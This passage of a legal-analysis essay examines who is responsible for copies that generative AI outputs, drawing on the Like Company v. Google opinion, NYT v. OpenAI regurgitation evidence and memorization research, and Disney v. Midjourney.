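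The right to make a publication available has a stricter condition. The article's form of expression must be recognizable *systematically* in the chatbot's answers to questions about it, so one unusual answer would generally not be enough. The court in the Suno case similarly held that a song which might take 176 attempts to produce was not available to the public.

### When the provider is responsible

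The Advocate General treated attribution as a separate step. In his view, the provider is responsible for these uses of press publications if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

Neither condition refers to how the user worded the prompt. In Munich, by contrast, the simplicity of GEMA's prompts was an important reason for holding OpenAI and Suno responsible. Under the Advocate General's test, a court would look at what the product normally does and what the provider has done to prevent copying. A user's request for a particular article would not by itself make the copy the user's act.

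The test allows a provider to blame the user in some cases. Suppose a chatbot's filters normally stop close copies of news articles, and a user spends an hour getting around them to extract one article piece by piece. If such copying is not part of the provider's business, the test implies that the provider is not responsible. The Munich court declined to decide who is responsible for a provoked output like this one.

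Whether a provider is responsible depends largely on what has to be "inherent" in its business model. Retrieving news articles is plainly part of a chatbot that answers questions about current events, so if retrieval is enough, almost every provider of one would meet the first condition, whatever its safeguards. But the Advocate General thinks chatbots may freely repeat facts, so the condition more plausibly refers to the infringing use, such as retelling articles so closely that nobody needs to visit the publisher's site. Providers could then avoid responsibility by designing their systems to report facts in new words and checking that they do.

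The second condition resembles the Court's 2021 YouTube ruling, in which the Court held that a video platform can itself be liable for its users' infringing uploads if it knows generally that they occur and fails to take appropriate technical measures against them. The Munich court refused to treat OpenAI as leniently as a platform because it regarded OpenAI as the direct infringer. A provider with good safeguards would therefore have a better defense under the Advocate General's test than under the German test of control over the act.

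### Live search and memorized text

The Advocate General's test concerns live search, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant pages after the user enters a prompt and adds text from them to the model's input. In the notation used earlier, the model works from both the prompt *z* and a retrieved document *d*, so the answer is (*g*<sub>φ</sub> ∘ *f*<sub>θ</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>(*z*, *d*). The protected words can come from *d* even if the parameters θ contain no trace of them.

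Live search helps the user-prompt defense in one respect, since the system fetches the article only because a user has asked for it. In the Munich case, the court could point to things OpenAI had done before anyone asked about a song, above all training models that memorized the lyrics. However, the provider's software determines whether to search, which page to use and how much of it to pass to the model, so Google's system chose *d* even though the Gemini user supplied *z*.

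A provider can also prevent copying more easily when it comes from live search than when it comes from memorized text, because it can stop retrieving a publisher's site without changing the model. Removing memorized text may require training a new model, which OpenAI told the Munich court would take six months, so an output filter might be the only quick measure. A rule requiring adequate measures is therefore easier to satisfy for live search.

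At the hearing, Judge Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google acknowledged the risk that a model memorizes text, Hong reported for Courthouse News. Google's lawyer replied that nobody could completely rule out memorization in a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of it in this case. The opinion deals with the trained model itself only in the part on training, which the Advocate General considers hypothetical.

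It is uncertain whether Gemini retrieved the dolphin article. The Hungarian court said that Gemini is not for information retrieval but also, in the same paragraph, that it collects data through Google Search. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* concludes that Gemini searched Google's index and summarized what it found. But Gemini's output included an invented pool, which suggests that the article was not in its input. The Advocate General only presumes that Gemini used the publisher's articles. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling*, from a group of independent scholars, calls the reference "factually murky" and urges the Court to be cautious.

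### The scholarly debate

The Kluwer post compares Gemini's summary to Google Translate. A user gives Google Translate the address of a web page, and it returns the page's content in another form. On this view, the user chooses the text and the provider only processes it. The comparison works well when a user pastes in an address or a whole article. It is weaker for the dolphin prompt, which left Google's system to find the right page, and it fails when a user asks for today's news and receives a close retelling of one publisher's report.

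Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that summaries which paraphrase an article within the limit of "very short extracts" do not infringe the publishers' right. They also argue that training is not in itself reproduction, because it records statistical patterns instead of storing protected expression. The Advocate General is stricter on paraphrase and says that new wording does not by itself make an answer lawful. This seems right if the law is meant to protect a publisher's investment, because a detailed paraphrase can replace an article as effectively as a quotation.

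On the publishers' side, Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* argues that an answer identical to a substantial part of an article is, on its face, a copy. This is persuasive evidence that a copy exists, but it does not establish who made it. The owner of a printer, for example, is not always the person who made the copies it prints. The publishers' better argument is that Google's system selected the article and composed the answer.

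Scholars also disagree about the consequences. According to a 2025 Verfassungsblog article, even legally correct answers would expose the lack of a coherent system for paying rightsholders. The European Copyright Society fears that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, with no guarantee that creators consent or receive a fair share.

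### What each answer would mean for providers

If the Court answers the fourth question with an unqualified yes, a provider could no longer avoid direct liability under the publishers' right by blaming the user's prompt. It could still argue that the chatbot's answer contained only facts or that an exception applied. But an unqualified yes would cover even the case where a user pastes in an article and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling. The provider would then be treated as having reproduced a text that the user supplied in full, which is hard to justify. The Court could avoid this result by limiting its yes to prompts that merely refer to a text.

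If the Court answers no, there would be a gap in the publishers' protection. Article 15 applies only to uses by online services, and the directive exempts private or non-commercial uses by individual users. If the user who asked for the dolphin summary made the copy, that user would normally not have infringed, and Like Company could not sue Google for making it. Like Company would then have to rely on the right to make publications available or on the technical copies made during retrieval. The German exception for private copying could have created the same gap in the lyrics case.

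If the Court adopts the Advocate General's conditions, the parties would argue less about individual prompts and more about the product. Publishers would try to show that close retellings are common, and providers would need evidence that their safeguards work. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* interprets the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

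Like Company could lose under any of these answers. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the Advocate General's test for infringement, and if the summary does not infringe, it does not matter who made it. The Hungarian court will decide that dispute by applying the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law to the facts.

The judgment will also bind other national courts that face a similar problem. It may come at about the same time as the appeal hearing in GEMA's case against OpenAI. A general ruling on who reproduces a text through a chatbot could decide part of that appeal. A ruling limited to live search would leave more for the parties to argue, because ChatGPT produced the song lyrics without searching the web.

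## The New York Times v. OpenAI: how much prompting it takes to reproduce an article

The Munich court did not decide how much effort a user must make before an output counts as the user's own act. *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in federal court in Manhattan, has produced unusually detailed evidence on that question, including tests with more than 250 million prompts and records of what ordinary people typed into ChatGPT. The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. In April 2025, its suit and about a dozen similar ones by book authors and other news publishers came together before Judge Sidney Stein, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

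### The exhibit and OpenAI's reply

Exhibit J to the complaint contains 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles almost word for word. The newspaper obtained them by prompting the model with the first few words or sentences of each article, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Unlike GEMA's questions about song lyrics, these prompts included part of the protected text. The dispute is over the text GPT-4 produced beyond the prompts.

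In February 2024 OpenAI answered that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI calls the results "forced regurgitation" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Two years later it was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

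OpenAI's objection that the *Times* breached its terms of use does little for its copyright defense. The *Times*'s side did use ChatGPT, so the terms may bind it, but a breach of contract does not determine who made a copy. The opening of an article is also not an unusual prompt, since readers often see those lines above a paywall. OpenAI has a stronger argument about the number of attempts, because an exhibit that contains only successes does not show whether a prompt works every time or once in a thousand.

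The exhibit is also limited because the user was the *Times* itself. If a court decided that the user made these copies, there would be no infringement, because a copyright owner does not infringe by copying its own articles. To guard against that result, the publishers needed evidence about other people's conversations and a legal claim that would still work if those people were the infringers.

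### The rulings on outputs and on users

The publishers at first claimed both direct and contributory infringement, and Judge Stein allowed both claims to proceed in April 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). The contributory claim assumed that users infringe when they obtain articles from ChatGPT and that OpenAI and Microsoft help them do so. The publishers could therefore still pursue that claim if the user-prompt defense defeated the direct one.

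In the same opinion he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgments. Texts that share only facts and ideas are not similar in the sense copyright requires. An output therefore generally has to come close to a news article's wording to infringe, which is why the parties argue so much about verbatim text.

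Novelists have more room than newspapers to sue over outputs, because copyright can protect a novel's characters and plot even when the words differ. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims over outputs, relying on two ChatGPT answers about books by George R.R. Martin. The authors object to accurate summaries of their books and to outlines for sequels, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). A user who asks for a sequel names the book but doesn't supply its characters or plot, so the dispute over pasting an article's opening into the prompt has little bearing on these claims.

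The publishers' fallback claim, that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users, did not last. In December 2025 Judge Stein let Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag, proceed with a contributory claim because the law of his circuit required only that OpenAI knew or should have known of users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned that the Supreme Court might soon reject that standard, and the Court did so in *Cox* in March 2026. The *Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June. In August the judge dismissed with prejudice the news publishers' claims that rested on infringement by end users, and he refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* group add new theories against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement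 claim* (2026). Much more now depends on who makes the copies in ChatGPT's answers, because if the court finds that users do, the publishers can no longer fall back on the argument that OpenAI contributed to the copying.

### What the chat logs were meant to show

Records of real conversations could show whether people outside the litigation get articles from ChatGPT, and what they type to get them. According to OpenAI, the publishers asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York also ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that continuing duty in October 2025.

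In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the claims. The figure came from the publishers' own expert, who expected 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant material, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to the court. OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Judge Wang refused, and Judge Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*; Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*).

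The irrelevant conversations turned out to be useful, mainly to OpenAI, because the relevant ones alone cannot show how rare they are. OpenAI's main argument about regurgitation now depends on the size of the sample it had resisted producing.

An output filter complicates any count because it can hide what the model would otherwise have produced. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation.

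The publishers do not trust the sample of 20 million conversations. In a July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it could search its logs, deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and replaced millions of the logs they had requested. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, which would deprive it of its best figures, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. The motion was still pending in September.

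### What the summary judgment papers say

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all moved for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. The publishers' motion presses the claims over outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider the issue unready against OpenAI until the judge decides on sanctions, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* explains. OpenAI brings up regurgitation for another purpose. It wants to show that training was fair use because the models rarely repeat what they learned from. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports these tests:

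| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of user conversations by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages (0.00012%) |
| Prompts about articles chosen at random, by the same expert | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| Adversarial prompts by the same expert | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of an article's text |
| Forced tests by the publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, partly on non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of the works; on average under 4.4% of the text of those works |

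The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in user conversations, from 0.000002 percent for *The Intercept* to 0.00011 percent for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. The longest verbatim passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words. In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI puts the rate for books at no more than 0.00007 percent, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

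These numbers make it hard to argue that people commonly use ChatGPT to read old *Times* articles for free. They are less useful for deciding who is responsible when it happens. A rate of 0.00012 percent is about one conversation in 833,000, but most conversations have nothing to do with news. If the publishers' expert was right to expect 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, 24 verbatim passages would be one for every 8 to 50 of them. At the overall rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such passages, and OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week.

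The share of articles depends just as much on how one counts. The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 157,000. But two-thirds of its articles appeared before 1981, and models tend to memorize texts that circulate in many copies. An average over millions of forgotten news items is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of a famous investigation that hundreds of websites have quoted.

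OpenAI compares the 4.4 percent with the Google Books case, where an appeals court approved the search service even though the plaintiffs' experts had pieced together 16 percent of a book from its snippets. That comparison may help on fair use, but it would not excuse a single answer that reproduced most of an article. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that any claim about a particular output "would require a separate analysis of copyright infringement."

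The experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. In 63 of them, according to OpenAI's expert, the source would have been obvious to the user. OpenAI cites this to rebut a separate claim that it concealed infringement. It could also support the user-prompt defense, if the source was obvious because the user had asked for the article or pasted in part of it. If the source was obvious because ChatGPT named it, the figure is not evidence of how the user prompted it. Even if users did ask for the articles, all 68 alleged regurgitations were in users' conversations, which weakens OpenAI's suggestion that only a hired consultant could obtain such text.

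The publishers' brief also lists custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall", "Remove Paywall" and "NYTimesGPT". GEMA's lawyers used the same kind of tool for some of their tests. The names suggest that at least some people want to use ChatGPT to read paywalled articles, but they do not show whether the tools succeed.

Live search, which OpenAI calls Browse, raises a separate dispute. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, thinks training was probably fair use but reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

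The law professor Matthew Sag, who also filed in support of neither party, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by the outputs a system produces "under realistic conditions". Under that approach, courts would give more weight to the logs than to Exhibit J or the 250 million forced prompts. The approach is well suited to deciding what a product is for, but less so to a claim over one copied article, because an output can infringe even if such outputs are rare.

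The publishers and OpenAI filed their replies to each other's motions on October 23. On November 6, Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. Stein had not decided the summary judgment motions as of Hendrix's report on November 11.

### Separating the model's contribution from the prompt's

Computer scientists describe what the lawyers are arguing about more exactly, using the term prefix-based extraction. A researcher gives the model only the opening of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the original text. A common target is the next 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Only the continuation counts, so the words the researcher supplied cannot inflate the result.

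The researcher can also calculate how likely the model is to succeed. The chance *q* of getting the exact continuation in one try is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens:

*q* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>

If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 99 percent, *q* is about 61 percent. At 90 percent per token, *q* falls to about 0.5 percent. At 50 percent, which is still high for a single token, *q* is about one in a quadrillion.

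If someone enters the same prompt *n* times, the chance that every try fails is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 1 percent, ten tries have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 176 tries, the number GEMA made for one song in the Suno case, have about an 83 percent chance. If *q* is 0.1 percent, 176 tries have only about a 16 percent chance, and it takes 693 tries to reach an even chance. Hayes and colleagues based a measure of memorization on this formula in 2025. The formula assumes that the prompt and settings stay the same, so it doesn't cover a person who rewrites the prompt after each failure to find one with a higher *q*.

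The formula partly supports each side in the *Times* case. OpenAI is right that a court needs to know how many failed tries went into Exhibit J. But persistence cannot explain a long verbatim passage, as with the lyrics in Munich. If each try had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of producing the passage, 250 million tries would have only about a one-in-four-million chance of producing it. The number of tries is therefore mainly evidence of how often ordinary users will see a text.

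### How much models memorize

Most published measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without a provider's filters. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether 17 such models would reproduce passages from 50 books when given the preceding text, a method called prefix-based extraction. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing each of the 50-token passages that together covered 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. For an earlier Meta model of similar size, the figure was 4.4 percent. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, Llama 3.1 70B's figure was about 0.13 percent.

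*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how the researchers then tried to obtain whole books. Prompted with a short snippet from the opening of the Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B generated all 304 pages, and the text matched the original by 99.2 percent. Many of the differences were American spellings in place of British ones. The software always chose among the most probable continuations, so it produced the same text each time. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model generated hundreds of pages of that novel almost verbatim.

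*Sandman Slim* served as a kind of control. It was also in Llama's training data, but when the researchers gave the model the novel's first few sentences, trying prompts of several lengths, it wrote a plausible story of its own about the same hero. So a prefix alone is not enough to reconstruct a book. Since the same method did reproduce another novel, the difference must lie mainly in the model.

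For many works the outcome falls between these extremes. Hundreds of attempts may fail for each one that reproduces 50 tokens exactly. Later work by the same group found that many of those failed attempts had produced close copies with small differences, so tests for exact matches understate memorization. Older estimates of the share of training data that is memorized range from 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on the model, the data and the method. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating any such figure as a general fact about AI. Researchers have also obtained near-verbatim book text from some commercial systems despite their safeguards.

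The publishers' results fit this uneven pattern, although they are not directly comparable. In its brief, OpenAI reports averages over large numbers of articles, most of them old, and averages hide the individual articles that a model has memorized. The chat logs are also hard to compare with the book studies. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers know little about how often models regurgitate text when no one is trying to extract it, so the logs in this case are valuable well beyond the lawsuit.

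### What a successful extraction proves

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work under copyright law. Extracting the work only reveals the copy, so in their view neither the user's intent nor the number of attempts can change who is responsible for it.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that extracting a text from a model does not by itself show that the model contains a copy. They accept that models encode information about their training data, but say that a successful extraction also depends on the user, who starts the process, writes a specific prompt and brings knowledge of the text. Researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, used prompts taken from the book, whereas a person can play any file on an MP3 player without knowing the song in advance.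 They compare a model to an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key, which holds all the information in the document but is arguably not a copy. They also compare it to a hard drive from which someone has deleted a file that an expert could still recover with enough effort and prior knowledge.

Their argument works well against weak evidence. If a passage appears once in a thousand tries, after a prompt that already contains the preceding paragraph, it is fair to ask how much of the result comes from the model. The argument works poorly for the Harry Potter book, where the "key" is a snippet from the first page, which anyone can read in a bookshop, and the model supplies the other 300 pages.

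Haviv and colleagues prefer to assess outputs. They ask whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. This approach does not clear providers of liability, and it can even detect infringements that extraction tests miss, such as a recognizable character in a picture that matches no training image. But providers can still make full use of the user-prompt defense.

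Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, expect US courts to compromise by holding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. No US court has yet ruled on the point. Under such a test, the prompt would matter even in deciding whether the model itself contains a copy, much as the Munich court relied on simple questions to show that ChatGPT's models contained the lyrics.

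Under that test, the Harry Potter book would very probably count as a copy in Llama 3.1 70B, and *Sandman Slim* would not. The *Times* would have to make its case article by article. An article that GPT-4 completes from its first sentence on most tries would qualify, but one that yields a few dozen words after thousands of attempts probably would not. The court cannot tell which of the 100 articles in Exhibit J belong in which group until it knows how many attempts each one took.

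## Disney v. Midjourney: who makes the copy under US law

On June 11, 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose software turns written descriptions into pictures, in federal court in Los Angeles. In some of the studios' examples, the user typed nothing that belonged to the studios, whereas the *Times*'s prompts contained part of each article. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court has joined the two cases.

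Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. The studios mainly argue that Midjourney itself makes, displays and distributes the pictures, and is therefore directly liable. They argue in the alternative that if subscribers are the direct infringers, Midjourney is secondarily liable.

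### Netcom and Cablevision

The volitional conduct requirement comes from a 1995 case about Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard. His messages passed through a small bulletin board service to Netcom, an internet provider, whose computers automatically copied them, stored them for several days and sent them on. The copyright holders sued Netcom as well as Erlich.

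Read literally, the strict liability rule made every company whose computers had relayed the messages an infringer. The California court avoided this result by requiring "some element of volition or causation". Because Netcom's system treated all messages alike, the court compared the company to someone who lets the public use their photocopier. It attributed the copying to Erlich. It left open whether Netcom was contributorily liable for doing nothing after the copyright holders complained.

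In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to a video recorder. The cable company Cablevision kept the recorder's hard disks on its own premises instead of in customers' homes. When a customer used the remote control to record a program, Cablevision's system stored a separate copy for that customer. Television and film companies, including Disney and Universal, argued that Cablevision made the copies because it owned and ran the machines. The court held that the customers made them. It reasoned that when a customer asks a shop employee for a copy, the employee makes it, whereas Cablevision's system carried out commands automatically and made no choice to copy.

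The Cablevision decision also helps the studios. The court contrasted the recorder, for which Cablevision picked only the channels, with video on demand, for which it picked the films itself. Justice Antonin Scalia developed this contrast in a 2014 dissent about the streaming service Aereo, arguing that photocopiers and video-on-demand services both respond automatically to customers, but only the on-demand service chooses the content. The Cablevision court also left open whether someone could contribute so much to a copy as to be directly liable even though another person had made it.

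Midjourney's case is in California, where the trial judge must follow the Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a dispute over photographs on a real estate website, the Ninth Circuit asked whether Zillow had exercised control beyond generally operating its site, selected the material, or instigated the copying. The court held Zillow directly liable for several thousand photographs its staff had selected and tagged, but not for those its software displayed automatically.

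### Does an image generator work like a recorder?

Like Cablevision's recorder, Midjourney acts only when a subscriber makes a request, and it then responds automatically. But a subscriber who records a program determines the whole content of the copy, because a broadcaster has already produced the program, while one who asks Midjourney for a picture leaves much or all of its content to the model. The Munich court distinguished ChatGPT from internet radio recorders for a similar reason.

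The studios' complaint contains dozens of prompts and the resulting pictures. These six, without their technical settings, show how little a user may need to supply:

| Prompt | Characters in the output | What the user supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda | The character's name |
| "Pixar" | Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* | A studio's name |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions | A description |
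| "animated toys" | *Toy Story* characters | A subject |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man | A genre |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa | A format |

The AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen had published the Minions, toys and "screencap" examples in January 2024.

These examples vary in strength. The description of the Minions lists their most recognizable features, and a human illustrator might also draw a Minion in response. A user who types "screencap" is requesting a frame from an existing film and so invites copying, although the model determines which film. The output from "superhero fight scene" is the hardest to blame on the user, because someone who wanted an original superhero could type the same words. If a court looked only at who submitted the prompt, the user would be the direct infringer. Under strict liability, it would not matter that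 the user never asked for Spider-Man.

Midjourney has a better argument when the prompt names a character, because such a prompt is closer to an order at a copy shop. Disney and Universal answer that even then, the pictures often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the user did not mention.

The studios allege that Midjourney's "own affirmative conduct" includes selecting the works its service makes available. This allegation fits the Ninth Circuit's test, but the studios also quote Midjourney's founder, David Holz, saying the company "grabs everything they can" for training. Collecting works indiscriminately is a weaker form of selection than licensing films one at a time, as a video-on-demand service does. The studios can reply that taking everything is also a choice, and that Midjourney filtered the collection before training.

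The training data may help settle who makes the copy. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the image and video training data for versions 4 through 8 of its image model and for its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The data includes captions. If many of them pair the name "Yoda" with frames from *Star Wars*, that would help explain how a four-letter name can produce a detailed image of the character.

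### Midjourney's answer and its filters

In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) calls its platform "an instrument for user expression" that assists with images only at users' direction. It says it cannot know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner notifies it and explains how the picture is being used, since a drawing of a famous character could be, for example, non-commercial fan art or social criticism. Midjourney also points to its terms of service, which forbid infringement, and says the studios should have sent takedown notices identifying specific pictures.

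In the same answer, Midjourney compares training to the way people learn to draw and says that the model synthesizes each picture from scratch. This comparison supports its claim that training is fair use, but it weakens the user-prompt defense. When an illustrator draws Darth Vader for a client, the illustrator makes the copy. The more of a picture the model composes, the less Midjourney resembles a company that runs a recorder. Midjourney can reply that software, unlike an illustrator, has no will, but the court would still have to decide whether the company's decisions in building and running the software count as volitional conduct.

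Not knowing about particular pictures is no defense to direct infringement for Midjourney, though it may matter more for damages. The takedown procedure works better for pictures already on Midjourney's website than for pictures nobody has generated yet, because a notice can remove an existing picture of Darth Vader but does not stop the model from generating another.

The studios say that before suing, they asked Midjourney to block their characters, either by rejecting prompts or by filtering the output images. They allege that other image services protect copyrighted characters and that Midjourney already restricts violence and nudity. Midjourney admits to those restrictions but denies the studios' other allegations about filtering.

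A company does not become the maker of a copy just by failing to install a filter. Cablevision could presumably have blocked recording on some channels, but its customers still made the recordings. The filters help the studios more with vicarious liability, as evidence that Midjourney could supervise its subscribers. The studios also allege that their characters draw customers to the service, to show that Midjourney profits directly from infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) quotes Yelena Ambartsumian, a copyright lawyer, who thinks that Midjourney avoids such controls because its users like recognizable characters.

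Midjourney can fairly object that filtering copyrighted characters differs from filtering nudity. Software may recognize Darth Vader about as easily as nudity, but it cannot easily determine whether a picture of him is a lawful parody, so a filter that blocks every picture of him would also block lawful parodies.

### What Cox requires

The studios' alternative claim depends on rules about products that people can use both lawfully and unlawfully. Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax VCR, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying because the machine was capable of commercially significant lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In 2005 the Court held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable despite its software's lawful uses because it had promoted the software for infringement.

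Under *Cox*, a plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion for the Court holds a service provider liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Thomas found no "express promotion, marketing, and intent to promote" infringement in Cox's case, and noted that Cox had sent warnings and terminated accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy*. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center explains that internet access was not tailored to infringement either, because it has substantial lawful uses.

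All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

An image generator is unlikely to count as tailored to infringement if the court considers the service as a whole. People use Midjourney for magazine covers and film set designs, among other things. The studios therefore need to prove inducement.

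### The motion over contributory liability

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt for judgment on the pleadings on the contributory claim. In such a motion, a defendant argues that a claim fails even if everything in the complaint is true. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already succeeded with this strategy.

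In its motion for judgment, Midjourney argued that some customers' misuse of its service does not make it liable, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). In August the studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney responded on August 25 that the studios' examples were unreasonable inferences and other people's conduct (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October (PayAuthors).

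Another judge in the same district had already allowed such a claim after *Cox*. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing MiniMax, the Chinese operator of the image and video generator Hailuo AI. The studios allege that MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", posted generated pictures of their characters on social media and paid Instagram users to promote the service with them. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld found in May 2026 that, on these allegations, MiniMax had plausibly taken affirmative steps to induce infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

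The evidence of promotion against Midjourney looks weaker. The company notes that the complaint's introduction alleges such marketing without giving examples. Later in the complaint, the studios rely mainly on the Explore page of Midjourney's website, where a search for "Iron Man" returns pictures the service generated for subscribers. They allege that Midjourney curates the results and uses the page to attract customers.

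A gallery of subscribers' pictures is weaker evidence of inducement than an advertisement with Spider-Man in it. But if Midjourney's staff choose which pictures to feature, the gallery is more like advertising. That choice could also support direct liability for displaying the pictures, as it did for the photographs that Zillow's staff selected. The contributory claim could survive this motion and still fail once the parties present evidence. The first district court decisions applying *Cox* also rested on allegations alone, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026).

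Judge Blumenfeld's order is also the closest an American court has come to deciding who makes a generative model's pictures. Based on sample outputs that the studios' lawyers had generated, he found it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He let both the direct and the secondary claims proceed, so he did not have to decide whether MiniMax or its users made the images. American courts have not yet settled how the volitional conduct rule applies to generative models.

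### If the user made the copy

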